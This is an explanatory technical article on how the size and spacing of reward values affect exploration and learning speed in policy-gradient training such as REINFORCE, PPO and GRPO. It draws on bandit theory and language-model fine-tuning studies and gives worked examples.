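# How reward size and spacing affect exploration in policy-gradient training

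## How policy-gradient training turns rewards into behaviour

Policy-gradient methods are a family of reinforcement-learning algorithms. In reinforcement learning, a program called the agent tries something, receives a number (the reward) for what it did, and changes so that later attempts score higher, without ever being shown a correct answer. Policy-gradient methods directly adjust the agent's rule for choosing actions, making choices that scored above average more likely and those that scored below average less likely. Engineers have used these methods for simulated robots and game-playing agents, and they are now a standard part of training large language models. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes two main uses in language-model training: training on scores from a model of human preferences, and training on verifiable rewards, which a rule or test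 computes, such as an answer check or unit tests.

Whoever sets up such a run has to choose the reward values. A program that fails its tests might score -1 or 0, one that passes some of them 0.5 or 0, and one that passes them all 1 or 10. Many of these choices give the highest reward to the same behaviour but lead to different training results, because the rewards also affect what the agent tries next.

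### Policies and the softmax function

A policy is a rule that assigns a probability to each output or action an agent can choose. A language model is a policy because it assigns a probability to every possible answer to a prompt. It picks one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and the probability of an answer is the product of its token probabilities. But Lambert notes that many implementations treat the whole answer as a single action with a single reward. The problem is then a bandit, the setting with the simplest theory, in which the agent makes one choice and receives one reward, with no later consequences.

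Most policies get their probabilities from the softmax function. Each output y has an unnormalised score θ(y), its logit, and

π(y) = exp(θ(y)) / Σ exp(θ(z)), summing over all outputs z.

The exponential makes every score positive, and the division makes the results add up to one. Only the differences between logits affect the probabilities. An output whose logit is 1 higher than another's is about 2.7 times as likely, and one whose logit is 3 higher is about 20 times as likely. No finite logit gives a probability of exactly zero, so a softmax policy can in principle produce any output, though in practice an output with a probability of one in a billion will almost never appear.

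### The update

Training tries to raise the expected reward, V = Σ π(y) r(y). The direct route would be to compute how V changes with each parameter and step uphill, but a language model has far too many possible answers to sum over. The way round this uses a fact from calculus: the gradient of a probability equals the probability times the gradient of its logarithm. So

∇V = Σ r(y) ∇π(y) = Σ π(y) r(y) ∇log π(y).

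The right-hand side is an average over the policy's own outputs. The agent can therefore estimate it by sampling a few outputs, scoring them and averaging. Williams (1992), in *Simple Statistical Gradient-Following Algorithms for Connectionist Reinforcement Learning*, built the REINFORCE algorithms on this idea. After each sample,

change in parameters = learning rate × (reward − baseline) × ∇log π(sampled output).

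In a policy-gradient update, the gradient of the log-probability is the direction that makes the sampled output more likely. The update multiplies this gradient by the learning rate, which sets the overall step size, and by a reward term. The sign of the reward term determines whether the update makes the output more or less likely, and its magnitude scales the size of the update.

The baseline is a number subtracted from the reward before the update, often an estimate of the average reward. Subtracting it reduces the noise in the gradient estimate without changing its average. The average stays the same because probabilities always sum to one, so the gradients of the log-probabilities average to zero under the policy's own sampling, and multiplying them all by the same number still gives zero. The reward minus the baseline is called the advantage. Training makes a sampled output more likely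 when its advantage is positive and less likely when it is negative.

For a softmax over separate logits, the update can be calculated by hand. Lattimore (2026) writes the whole algorithm in six lines in *A Diffusion Analysis of Policy Gradient for Stochastic Bandits*. The sampled output's logit moves by learning rate × advantage × (1 − its probability). Every other logit moves the opposite way, by learning rate × advantage × that output's probability. Suppose outputs A, B and C have probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20%, the learning rate is 0.1, and the agent samples B with an advantage of +1. B's logit rises by 0.07, A's falls by 0.05 and C's falls by 0.02. The new probabilities are 47.9%, 32.4% and 19.7%.

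With an advantage of -1, the signs flip and the probabilities become 52.1%, 27.7% and 20.2%. Nearly all of the 2.3 points that B loses go to A, only because A was already common. A bad score moves probability away from the sampled output but doesn't indicate which alternative is good.

Averaging over everything the policy might sample gives a formula that explains a good deal of what goes wrong in practice. Take the baseline to be the policy's true average reward, V, so that the advantage is A(y) = r(y) − V. The advantages, weighted by probability, then sum to zero, most of the terms cancel, and

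expected change in the logit of y = learning rate × π(y) × A(y).

Baudry, Johnson and colleagues (2025), in *Does Stochastic Gradient really succeed for Bandits?*, derive the same relation in terms of gaps, where a gap is the difference in mean reward between the best option and another. They conclude that an option's logit should rise only if the option is better than the policy's current average. Because that average changes during training, the logit of an output with a mean reward of 0.2 should rise while the average is 0 and fall once the average has passed 0.2.

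The other factor, π(y), is the probability that the policy produces output y. Training barely raises the probability of an excellent output that the policy almost never produces. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss and colleagues, 2026) shows that this holds even with exact gradients, which are calculated from every possible output rather than a sample. The softmax scales each output's contribution by its probability.

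The formula is exact only when each output has its own logit. In a neural network, outputs share parameters, so reinforcing one answer also changes the logits of others. Shang and colleagues' version of the formula includes an extra term for this effect, which moves outputs with similar internal features up or down together. A rare answer can therefore become more likely when a similar, common answer is reinforced, which the bandit calculation leaves out.

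### PPO and GRPO

Plain REINFORCE uses each batch of samples for one step, because its formula holds only for samples from the current policy. Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), introduced by John Schulman and colleagues in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (2017), takes several steps on the same batch. It tracks the ratio of an output's current probability to its probability when the agent sampled it, and maximises the smaller of ratio × advantage and the same product with the ratio clipped to the range from 1 − ε to 1 + ε. Schulman and colleagues argue that the updates would be far too large without a constraint of this kind. With ε at 0.2, a common setting, an output with a positive advantage contributes no further gradient once it is 20% likelier than when it was sampled, and one with a negative advantage contributes none once it is 20% less likely. For a single choice with a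 positive advantage, the limit is reached when its probability rises from 1% to about 1.2%, or from 20% to about 24%. Inside the clipping range, PPO behaves much like REINFORCE. Its baseline usually comes from a second network, the value function, which is trained to predict the reward.

Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) drops that second network, which saves a lot of memory when training a language model. Researchers at DeepSeek introduced it in *DeepSeekMath* (2024) as a variant of PPO. The model writes a group of answers to the same prompt, and each answer's advantage is its reward minus the group's mean, divided by the group's standard deviation. If one answer in four scores 1 and the others score 0, the mean is 0.25, and the advantages are about 1.73 for the first answer and -0.58 for each of the others. Dividing by the standard deviation rescales each group's advantages by an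 amount that depends on its mix of rewards. Standard GRPO keeps PPO's clipping and gives every token in an answer the same advantage. *OR Else* (2026) points out that how much a group can contribute depends on its size and on how varied its rewards are. If all four answers score the same, their advantages are zero and the reward produces no update.

### Exploration by sampling alone

None of these algorithms, in its basic form, has a separate mechanism for trying new things. Some bandit methods do, such as upper-confidence-bound algorithms, which count how often each option has been tried and revisit those with few trials. A policy-gradient agent learns only about the outputs its current policy produces, and each update changes what it will produce next. Once one output has 90% of the probability, all the others together get about 10% of the samples.

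Baudry and colleagues describe a case where this goes badly. The best option pays +1 or -1 at random, with a slightly positive average, and the alternatives always pay 0. A run of early losses makes the agent unlikely to choose the best option. If the probability of choosing it falls to 1/(2T) or lower, where T is the total number of rounds, there is a better than even chance that the agent never samples it again. The reward is sound, but a few unlucky samples steer the agent away from the best option, and it then stops collecting the data that would correct the error.

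Lattimore finds something similar with two nearly equal options among many poor ones. As the poor options lose probability, both good ones gain it, but unless the learning rate is very small, one of the two, determined at random, has almost all the probability by the time the poor options are negligible. It may be the slightly worse one. This analysis uses a continuous-time approximation of the algorithm, but Lattimore's simulations of the ordinary version behave the same way.

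In work cited by Baudry and colleagues, Mei and colleagues proved that the sampled softmax method eventually converges to the best option with any constant learning rate. The proof gives no useful limit on how long this takes, so a training run may end before the method converges.

### Three ways to change a reward function

Call each distinct score that a reward function can give a reward level. The full reward is the highest level, for the behaviour the designer intends, and a partial reward is a level between failure and full reward, for meeting part of the goal. Take levels of 1 for full success, 0.8 for partial success and -1 for failure. A designer can change them in three different ways, which are easy to confuse:

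- Multiply every level by a positive constant. Multiplying by 10 gives 10, 8 and -10.
- Add a constant to every level. Adding 1 gives 2, 1.8 and 0.
- Move one level relative to the others. Lowering the partial reward to 0 gives 1, 0 and -1.

Spacing is the difference between reward levels relative to the whole range. The rewards for full and partial success start out 0.2 apart on a range of 2, so the gap is 10% of the range. Multiplying every reward by the same positive number, or adding the same number to each, keeps the gap at 10%, but lowering the partial reward to 0 increases it to 50%.

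The agent maximises the return, which Lambert defines as the sum of the rewards along the way, with later ones possibly discounted. Multiplying every reward by 10 multiplies every policy's expected return by 10, so the ranking of policies doesn't change. Adding a constant to every reward also preserves the ranking if every episode (one complete attempt at the task) has the same number of rewarded steps. If the number varies, a positive constant favours long episodes and a negative one favours short ones, because adding c to each of T steps adds c × T to an undiscounted return.

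A robot that receives a reward of 10 for reaching a door and 0 for every other step gets a return of 10 whether it takes 5 steps or 50. Adding 1 to the reward for every step raises the return to 15 for the quick route and 60 for the slow one, so the best policy is now to delay reaching the door. Subtracting 1 instead gives returns of 5 and -40. Discounting shrinks the effect without removing it. Language-model training mostly avoids the problem because it usually scores only the finished answer, so the constant is added once, whatever the answer's length. The problem returns if a designer adds a reward or penalty for each token or tool call.

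Changing one reward level can change which of two policies scores higher, even in a bandit. Suppose one policy always produces the partly correct output, while another produces the fully correct output half the time and a wrong one the other half. If fully correct, partly correct and wrong outputs earn 1, 0.8 and -1, the first policy averages 0.8 and the second averages 0. If the partial reward drops to -1, the first policy averages -1 and the second still averages 0, so the second is now better. In both cases, the best policy is to always produce the fully correct output, which scores 1. A designer can therefore change the lower rewards a lot without changing the best policy, as long as the full reward stays strictly highest.

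Much of the writing on bad rewards concerns reward hacking, where the highest-scoring behaviour is something the designer never wanted. A separate question is when training will find the intended policy, given a reward that ranks it highest. The answer depends on both the reward and the policy that training starts from, and comparing how two reward functions rank policies is not enough to determine it. Shang and colleagues prove, for bandits with softmax policies, that some reward errors speed up learning even though they reorder policies, and they note that errors that preserve the order can slow it down.

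### A worked example

Suppose a coding task has 81 possible outputs. The untrained policy produces the one fully correct program 1% of the time, the one partly correct program 20% of the time, and each of the 79 wrong outputs 1% of the time. The reward is 1 for the correct program, 0.8 for the partly correct one and -1 for a wrong output. Shang and colleagues used these reward levels in a simulation with five outputs. The starting probabilities here are illustrative and differ from theirs.

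The average reward at the start is

V = 0.01 × 1 + 0.20 × 0.8 + 0.79 × (−1) = 0.01 + 0.16 − 0.79 = −0.62.

Subtracting it from each reward gives the advantages:

| Output | How many | Probability of each | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully correct | 1 | 1% | 1 | 1.62 |
| Partly correct | 1 | 20% | 0.8 | 1.42 |
| Wrong | 79 | 1% | -1 | -0.38 |

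## Estimating whether training will ever reach the full reward

The fully correct program in the coding example has the largest advantage in the table, but the untrained policy writes it only once in a hundred attempts. If the policy wrote it once in a hundred thousand attempts, the advantages would be almost the same, but training would probably never produce it. So before choosing reward values, it makes sense to estimate how often the starting policy earns each reward level, especially the highest.

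### The sampling arithmetic

If a policy earns the full reward with probability p on each attempt, the chance of at least one success in n independent attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^n. Language-model training often samples only a small group of answers per prompt. *SCOPE-RL* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2026), for example, samples 8. The table below assumes 1,024 attempts per training step (128 prompts with 8 answers each) and a success rate that is the same for every prompt and stays constant.

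| Success rate | Chance of a success in a group of 8 | In a group of 64 | In a batch of 1,024 | Expected successes in 1,000 batches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 7.7% | 47.4% | over 99.99% | 10,240 |
| 0.1% | 0.8% | 6.2% | 64.1% | 1,024 |
| 0.001% | 0.008% | 0.064% | 1.0% | 10 |

At a 1% success rate, most groups contain no success, but each batch has about ten, which gives training something to reinforce. At 0.001%, a success occurs about once in a hundred batches, or about ten times in a run of 1,000 batches. If there are thousands of training prompts, those successes will probably be on different prompts, and each will make one answer slightly more likely.

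By the same formula, a short test with no successes rules out only high success rates. After n failures in a row, the 95% upper confidence bound on the true rate is about 3/n for large n. The bound is 31% after 8 failures and 2.3% after 128. Ruling out a rate of 0.1% takes about 3,000 failures in a row.

The average success rate across prompts can also be misleading. An average of 1% might mean that the policy solves every prompt 1% of the time, or that it always solves one prompt in a hundred and never solves the rest. In the second case, no group contains both successes and failures, so GRPO provides no learning signal.

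A prompt that the starting policy never solves in testing may become solvable during training, because training on other prompts also changes the policy. Liu and colleagues gave the model Qwen3-8B-Instruct 128 attempts at each problem from AIME 2024, a US mathematics competition. The model solved 67% of the problems at least once before GRPO training on other problems, and 90% afterward.

### Why a larger reward does not help

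If no sample in a batch earns the full reward, its value never enters the update, so increasing the reward for a rare success from 1 to 10 or 1,000 doesn't change what the model learns from that batch.

When a success is rare, a larger reward can make the update from it larger. On average this compensates for the rarity, because the expected change in a logit is proportional to probability times advantage. In practice, though, the agent gets no signal for long stretches and then takes one very large step based on a single sample. With GRPO, changing the rewards from 0 and 1 to 0 and 10 has no effect on the size of the step, because dividing by the standard deviation cancels the increase.

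Even with exact gradients, changing the reward for rare outputs has little effect. Shang and colleagues prove a limit on it by comparing training on two reward functions that differ only for a set of outputs that the starting policy rarely produces. The two trained policies stay within a distance ε of each other up to training time T if the starting probability of that set is at most

2ε / (Δ × exp(10B²T)).

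Here Δ is the largest difference between the two rewards, B is the length of the longest feature vector (the numbers that describe an output to the policy), and ε limits how far the policies' probabilities for any set of outputs can differ. Since Δ only divides the expression, a tenfold larger change in reward still has a negligible effect if the outputs are ten times rarer. But training time is in the exponent, so the guarantee weakens quickly as a run gets longer and doesn't show that a rare output stays rare forever.

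### How training time grows with distance

*Spatial but Not Temporal Reward Sparsity Drives Slow Policy Learning* (Vastola and Rajan, 2026) derives how much longer training takes in a simple pursuit task when the rewarded behaviour is further from what the policy does at the start. This is hard to calculate for a neural network. In the task, an agent moves through a D-dimensional space by choosing a sequence of velocities. Its reward follows a bell curve centred on a target, so it is high only if the agent ends up close to the target, and there is a small penalty for effort. The agent uses REINFORCE to learn its average velocity at each step, and explores by adding random noise to that average.

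The speed of learning depends on what Vastola and Rajan call the hitting probability, though it is strictly a probability density. If the noise is equal in all directions,

hitting probability = (β/2π)^(D/2) × exp(−βd²/2),

where d is the distance from the agent's average endpoint to the target. The quantity 1/β is the effective target size: the squared width of the bell curve plus the variance of the exploration noise. A wider reward or a noisier policy makes the target easier to hit. Once d is more than about one target width (1/√β), the exponential term shrinks rapidly and the learning signal shrinks with it. For an agent that starts far away,

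training time ≈ 1/(ηgβ²) × (2π/β)^(D/2) × exp(βd²/2) / d²,

where η is the learning rate and g is the reward size.

Doubling the reward halves the training time. Distance matters far more, because training time grows exponentially with its square. By the exact version of this formula, starting 6 target widths away instead of 4 makes training roughly 9,000 times as long, and the reward would have to grow by the same factor to make up for it.

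Extra dimensions have a similar effect, because each one adds its own error to d². With a target width of 1 and an initial error of 1 in each dimension, every extra dimension multiplies training time by about 4. With an error of 2, the factor is about 18. Part of this increase comes from Vastola and Rajan defining g as the volume under the bell curve rather than its height. If the height stays constant instead and the exploration noise is small, the factors drop to about 1.6 and 7, but training time still grows exponentially with the number of dimensions.

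Delaying the reward did much less harm. The number of steps before the reward had almost no effect on how long the agent took to reach the target. The agent first learned to get there by a crooked path, then straightened the path in a comparatively short second phase. However, the set-up favours this result, because Vastola and Rajan scale the learning rate with the number of steps, give each step its own parameters and use exact average gradients. Exact gradients remove sampling noise, and that noise is a large part of what makes delayed rewards difficult in practice.

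They also find two conditions under which training time grows only polynomially with distance:

- **Well-chosen exploration noise.** The best noise stretches along the line to the target, over roughly the remaining distance, and stops once the agent is within one target width. Training time then grows with the cube of the initial distance, and starting 6 widths away instead of 4 takes only a little over three times as long. But calculating this noise requires knowing where the target is, so it is a best case and not a usable method. Training time also still grows exponentially with dimension.
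- **Variable states.** Suppose the target's position depends on something that the agent observes and that changes between episodes. Errors in how the agent responds to the observation scatter its endpoints, and some of them land near the target. Early in training these errors grow before they shrink, which widens the search without anyone adjusting the noise. The analysis assumes that the observations vary a great deal.

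The model is deliberately simple, with a linear policy and an agent that fixes all its moves in advance. Vastola and Rajan don't claim that it describes every environment. The figures above don't carry over to language models, whose answers have no obvious distance from a correct one.

For a softmax policy with a separate logit for each output, starting probability plays a similar role to distance. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) prove in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* that, under a suitable reward function, the time to reach a chosen improvement is at most proportional to 1 divided by the starting probability of a good enough output. This upper limit on the time is therefore 1,000 times as long for an output that starts at 0.001% as for one that starts at 1%. The result also assumes exact gradients.

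### When nearly all samples score the same

A policy learns nothing from a prompt on which every answer gets the same reward, whether that reward is 0.8 or 0.

Razin, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Vanishing Gradients in Reinforcement Finetuning of Language Models*, proved a limit on the learning signal from a single prompt:

size of the gradient ≤ 6Lγ × (standard deviation of the reward)^(2/3),

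where L is the length of the output and γ measures how strongly the model's logits respond to its parameters. The average reward doesn't appear, so the limit is just as tight for a prompt with mediocre scores as for one with terrible scores. Optimisers such as Adam, which rescale the gradient, don't solve the problem. They rescale the whole batch together, and a prompt with almost no spread in its rewards still contributes almost nothing compared with the others.

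The experiments used GPT-2 and T5-base, small models by current standards, on the seven datasets of GRUE, a text-generation benchmark. In three datasets, many prompts had low average rewards with almost no spread in reward, and PPO barely improved them. Poor exploration could have explained this, so Razin and colleagues also built classification tasks with so few labels that the gradient could be calculated exactly. Training still stalled on the examples with low reward spread, while supervised training on the correct labels solved them quickly.

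On NarrativeQA, a question-answering dataset, PPO with default settings reached an average training reward of 0.10. The usual adjustments (higher learning rates, higher sampling temperatures and a bonus for randomness) all gave lower rewards. Supervised training on example answers before PPO raised the reward to 0.54. On some datasets, supervised training with 1% of the examples and 40% of the training steps was enough to get 96% of the reward that the full supervised phase gave.

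The 2025 paper extends the analysis to reward models, which are networks trained to predict human preferences. Developers usually judge a reward model by its accuracy, or how often it ranks two answers correctly. Razin and colleagues prove that training with a perfectly accurate reward model can still be arbitrarily slow if the model gives nearly equal scores to the answers the policy is likely to produce.

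To test this, they trained a language model, Pythia-2.8B, with several reward functions normalised to the same scale. A separate, high-quality reward model served as the true reward. Five reward functions were imperfect models of it, with variances between 0.31 and 0.63 under the starting policy. Another ranked every pair of answers correctly but had its scores squeezed together, which cut the variance to 0.11. Training with the squeezed version raised the true reward significantly more slowly than training with the less accurate models. Variance had a correlation of 0.83 with the gain in true reward after one pass through the data, while accuracy on the policy's own answers had a correlation of -0.28. These correlations rest on only a handful of reward functions. Accuracy matters more in longer runs, where the true reward can start to fall if the reward model is inaccurate.

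The normalisation was necessary because multiplying every reward by 10 multiplies the variance by 100 without changing the spacing. Variance also depends on the policy, since a reward level adds little if the policy rarely reaches it. In the coding example the variance is 0.54, and the fully correct program accounts for only about 5% of it, so the variance would be nearly as high if the policy could never write that program. High variance is therefore evidence that training will change the policy, but not that the policy will move towards the full reward.

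### The share of prompts with a usable signal

For group-based methods such as GRPO, there is a simple measure of how much of the training set is doing any work. Liu and colleagues define it as the probability that a randomly chosen prompt has a reward variance above zero within its group of samples. *LEEPS* (2026) calls the same quantity the non-trivial ratio. With rewards of 0 and 1, a prompt with success rate p and a group of G samples provides a signal with probability

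1 − p^G − (1 − p)^G.

The probability that a group of 8 samples contains both successes and failures is 99% at a success rate of 50%, 57% at 10% and 8% at 1%. It is also 8% at a success rate of 99%, where most groups contain only successes.

Suppose a training set has 1,000 prompts, and the policy's success rate is 0.1% on 600 of them, 30% on 300 and 99% on 100. One pass through the data gives about 5 usable groups from the hardest prompts, 283 from the middle ones and 8 from the easiest. About 30% of the groups are usable, but hardly any of those come from the prompts that the policy most needs to learn.

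An all-fail group can still be harmful. Many runs include a KL penalty, which discourages the model from drifting away from its starting point. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) describes training on 190 mathematics problems on which 512 samples had either all succeeded or all failed. The advantages vanished, and the KL penalty dominated the updates. *Train Less, Learn More* (2026) compares two GRPO variants across training checkpoints and reports that a higher share of all-fail prompts went with worse relative performance (a correlation of -0.86). That doesn't establish the cause, because a weaker model will also fail more prompts.

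If every group fails, the reward gives the model nothing to learn from. *What Broke & Why* (2026) describes a run whose reward stayed at 0.000 for 156 steps because the model could not do the task at all. A single prompt that stays at zero is less worrying if other prompts are producing updates. *What Drives the Zero-to-One Jump?* (2026) reports that hard prompts often go many steps without a success and then abruptly become solved. But improvement on easy prompts doesn't reliably spread to hard ones. *POPE* (2026) describes models that got better at easy problems but stopped learning on hard ones, even with larger batches or longer training.

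### What to do before training

1. Sample from the starting policy, using the same prompts, temperature, length limit and grader as the training run. With 200 prompts and 64 answers each, there are 12,800 scores.
2. Count the answers at each reward level, separately for each prompt. With partial rewards, the share of prompts with a usable signal can be high even if no answer earns the full reward, so count the prompts with at least one full reward as well.
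3. Multiply the average rate of full reward by the number of answers in a training batch. If the result is well below one, most updates will contain no example of the intended behaviour.
4. If the full reward is missing or nearly so, read some of the failures to check that the grader isn't rejecting good answers. Then change the tasks or the starting policy, and sample again.

Adding easier tasks can work even when the policy never solves the original ones. Prakash and Buvanesh (2025), in *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?*, trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters to find a path through a star-shaped graph with ten branches of length ten. Plain reinforcement learning never earned a reward, and three methods intended to give denser feedback or more varied answers also failed. All four methods did learn a small version of the task that the model could already solve about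 20% of the time.

Mixing in an equal number of graphs with five branches of length five solved the problem without any change to the algorithm. Much easier graphs, with only two branches, didn't help because the model learned to explore two branches and then answer, which doesn't work when there are ten. A mixture of all the difficulties also worked, so the designer didn't have to guess which difficulty would work. The experiments used one small model on one artificial task, and Prakash and Buvanesh leave open how far the result extends to mathematics or programming.

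The alternative is to change the starting policy. The best-supported way is a short phase of supervised training on example solutions, which is particularly useful when the model fails because its output has the wrong format. *VeriGraph* (2026) describes a data-analysis agent that rarely produced a valid final submission when reinforcement learning began from the base model. Training it on example solutions beforehand taught it the format, so reinforcement learning could then improve how well it did the task.

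A better prompt can also raise the starting success rate. In *P^2O* (2026), the model failed all six attempts on 559 problems, then solved 202 of them at least once in six more attempts with an optimised prompt template. The template probably accounts for only part of this improvement. A model with a 10% chance of solving a problem on each attempt fails six times in a row more than half the time, so some of the 202 would have been solved in six more attempts with the original prompt.

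Partial rewards and exploration bonuses might also help when success is rare, but unlike easier tasks or a better starting policy, they change the reward function.

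## Setting the overall size of the rewards

The simplest change to a reward function is to multiply every level by the same positive number. This doesn't change the best policy or the relative spacing of the levels, and it can't help an agent learn from a success it never samples. But it does change how far each sample moves the policy, and so how quickly the agent commits to whatever it has found so far.

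### Reward size as learning rate

If every reward in the plain update grows by a factor c, and the baseline grows with them, then

learning rate × (c × reward − c × baseline) × ∇log π = (c × learning rate) × (reward − baseline) × ∇log π.

Rewards of 10, 8 and -10 at a learning rate of 0.01 produce exactly the same training run as rewards of 1, 0.8 and -1 at a learning rate of 0.1, provided that any baseline subtracted from the rewards is also ten times larger. A baseline that averages recent rewards scales with them automatically, but a fixed baseline of 0.5 would have to be changed to 5.

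In the earlier example, outputs A, B and C had probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20%. At a learning rate of 0.1, one sample of B with an advantage of +1 raised B's probability from 30% to 32.4%. With rewards ten times larger, the same sample raises it to 56.4% and lowers A's to 28.3%, so B becomes the most likely output after a single chance sample.

### What breaks the equivalence

Most training code adds components that respond to reward size in their own ways.

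The Adam optimiser divides each parameter's step by a running estimate of how large that parameter's gradients have been. Making all rewards ten times larger from the start multiplies both the gradient and the estimate by ten, so the factor cancels. With Adam's usual settings, the first success after a long stretch of zero gradients moves each affected parameter by about 3.2 times the learning rate, whether the reward is 1 or 1,000.

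Gradient clipping caps the total length of the gradient. *Implementation Matters in Deep Policy Gradients* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2020) describes a cap of 0.5 in OpenAI's widely used PPO code. With that cap, if rewards grow tenfold, a gradient of length 0.2 grows to 2 and is clipped to 0.5, so the step grows by a factor of 2.5 instead of 10. Once every gradient exceeds the cap, larger rewards don't change the step length.

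PPO's clipping limits policy changes less strictly than its formula suggests. It removes an output's gradient only after the ratio of the output's new probability to its old one has left the permitted range, so the first step on each batch is unclipped and can overshoot that range. Engstrom and colleagues found that PPO agents on a simulated humanoid consistently exceeded the ratio limit, even with well-tuned settings.

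If rewards are ten times larger, a learned value function has to predict returns that are ten times larger. Its outputs usually start near zero, so the baseline is too small until they grow to match the returns. Larger value errors can also shrink the policy's gradient if a single cap limits the combined length of both gradients. Suppose the code normalises advantages, so that the policy's gradient has length 0.3 at any reward size, and the value function's gradient has length 0.4. Their combined length is 0.5, which just reaches a cap of 0.5. If larger rewards raise the value function's gradient to 4, the cap shrinks both gradients by a factor of eight, and the policy's drops to about 0.04. Adam can undo a constant shrinkage, but not one that varies from batch to batch.

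### Reward size against entropy and KL terms

Many runs add a KL penalty or a bonus for entropy, which measures how evenly the policy spreads its probability. The designer fixes the weight of this term in advance. Multiplying the rewards by 10 then has the same effect on the best policy as dividing the weight by 10, so larger rewards mean less exploration.

For a bandit with entropy weight α, the policy that maximises reward plus bonus is

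π(y) ∝ exp(r(y) / α).

In the coding example, the fully correct program gets a reward of 1 and the partly correct one gets 0.8. With α = 0.1, the best policy writes the fully correct program about 7.4 times as often as the partly correct one. With rewards of 10 and 8 and the same α, the ratio is about 485 million, and the bonus has practically no influence.

With a KL penalty of weight β, the starting model's probabilities π₀ enter as well:

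π(y) ∝ π₀(y) × exp(r(y) / β).

Suppose the starting model gives the one correct answer a probability of 1%, every other answer earns 0, and β is 0.2. The correct answer's final probability under the best policy depends heavily on its reward:

| Reward for the correct answer | Final probability |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 11% |
| 1 | 60% |
| 2 | 99.6% |

A training run may stop well short of the policy that maximizes its objective. Still, a designer who rescales the rewards should multiply the entropy or KL weight by the same factor, or treat the change as a deliberate cut in exploration. Standard GRPO is an exception because it divides out the reward size before adding the KL term.

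### A threshold in the two-armed bandit

Baudry and colleagues determine almost exactly how large an update is too large in the smallest possible problem. An agent chooses repeatedly between two options whose rewards lie between -1 and 1. It starts with equal probabilities and uses the plain softmax update without a baseline. They measure success by regret, the total expected reward that the agent loses compared with always choosing the better option.

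The answer depends on the gap Δ between the two mean rewards. If the learning rate η is a little below Δ or lower, then after T rounds

regret ≤ log(1 + 4ηΔT) / (2η) + Δ / (2η(Δ − ηC)),

where C is slightly above 1 for small learning rates. The condition for this bound is ηC < Δ. Regret then grows only with the logarithm of T, so the agent loses less and less per round.

Above the threshold, no such guarantee is possible. The hard case is the one described earlier, in which the better option pays +1 or -1 at random and the other always pays 0. If η exceeds

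½ × log(1 + 2Δ / (1 − Δ)),

regret grows at least as fast as a power of T. Ignoring logarithmic factors, the power is 1 minus the threshold divided by η. For small gaps the threshold is almost equal to Δ.

With a gap of 0.2, the guarantee covers learning rates up to about 0.177, and rates above 0.203 fail in the hard case. At a rate of 0.05, which is within the guarantee, the formula limits regret to about 80 after 20,000 rounds, compared with 2,000 for choosing at random. Running ten times as many rounds raises that limit by only about 23.

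Multiplying the rewards by 10 while keeping the learning rate at 0.05 gives the same updates as training on the original bandit with a learning rate of 0.5, which is well above the threshold. In the hard case, regret over T rounds then grows at least roughly as T^0.59, so ten times as many rounds multiply this lower bound by about four.

Multiplying all rewards by 10 divides the permitted learning rate by 10. The gap grows from 0.2 to 2, but the noise grows too. For rewards between -R and R, the threshold is roughly the gap divided by R², which here is 2/100, or 0.02, so a learning rate of 0.05 is above it. An earlier paper, *Stochastic Gradient Succeeds for Bandits* (Mei, Zhong and colleagues, 2023), requires a learning rate below 2/(9R) for one step of its proof, and this limit also falls by a factor of 10 when R is multiplied by 10.

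The threshold is for the worst-case reward distribution. Baudry and colleagues show that if the better option always gives a reward of 0 and the other always gives -Δ, regret is logarithmic at any learning rate. The range of safe learning rates is also wider when rewards are typically much smaller than their maximum, as with clicks on advertisements. When the gap is unknown, they suggest a learning rate of √(log T / T) for T rounds, or about 0.022 for 20,000 rounds, which keeps regret to the order of √(T log T).

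The threshold also falls as the number of options, K, grows. Baudry and colleagues prove that guaranteeing logarithmic regret requires a learning rate that shrinks in inverse proportion to K, and they conjecture a limit near 2Δ/K. A language model has far too many possible answers for this to give a usable setting, and the theory doesn't account for parameters shared between answers.

### Successful and failed runs

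Above the threshold, averaging regret over all runs obscures the difference between successful and failed ones. Baudry and colleagues split regret into a part that stays logarithmic at every learning rate and a part that comes from failed runs, in which the agent keeps neglecting the better option. In successful runs, regret is roughly proportional to log(T)/η, so a higher learning rate lowers regret in those runs but also makes failures more common.

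They ran 10,000 simulations with two options that each pay +1 or -1, one with a mean of 0.1 and the other with a mean of 0. The table gives the share of runs that lost more than choosing at random would have:

| Learning rate | After 5,000 rounds | After 10,000 | After 20,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 (half the gap) | 0.7% | 0.2% | 0.06% |
| 0.1 (the gap) | 2.3% | 1% | 0.5% |
| 0.2 (twice the gap) | 7.6% | 5.4% | 3.6% |
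| 0.5 (five times the gap) | 19.9% | 17.6% | 15.5% |

At five times the gap, more than 80% of runs do well, and they do so faster than runs at a safe rate. Someone who tests a large reward scale with two or three random seeds will often see only good runs and conclude that the scale is fine.

### Why convergence at any learning rate is little comfort

The threshold seems to contradict the result, mentioned earlier, that this algorithm eventually converges to the best option at any constant learning rate. *Small steps no more* (Mei, Dai and colleagues, 2024) proves that this happens with probability 1 if no two options have the same mean reward.

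The proof depends on the factor (1 − probability) in the softmax update. This factor shrinks an option's updates towards zero as its probability approaches 1, so the probability can't approach 1 fast enough for the agent to stop sampling all the other options. The agent therefore samples at least two options infinitely often. The proof then shows that the best option must be among them, and that its steady advantage outweighs the noise over an infinite run.

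Both results hold because one concerns whether training eventually converges and the other concerns how much regret accumulates along the way. If total regret grows as T^0.59, average regret per round still shrinks towards zero, which is consistent with eventual convergence. A run in which the best option's probability has fallen to one in a million does recover, but it needs about a million rounds just to sample that option once.

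Baudry and colleagues conjecture that in hard cases the expected squared probability of choosing the worse option falls as t^(−Δ/η), where t is the number of rounds and Δ is the gap. Their reported failure rates fit this well. From 5,000 to 20,000 rounds, the formula predicts a drop by a factor of 2 when η is twice the gap and 1.3 when η is five times the gap, and the reported drops are 2.1 and 1.3. If the pattern continued, reducing the failure rate from 15.5% to 1% when η is five times the gap would take a run about 900,000 times as long.

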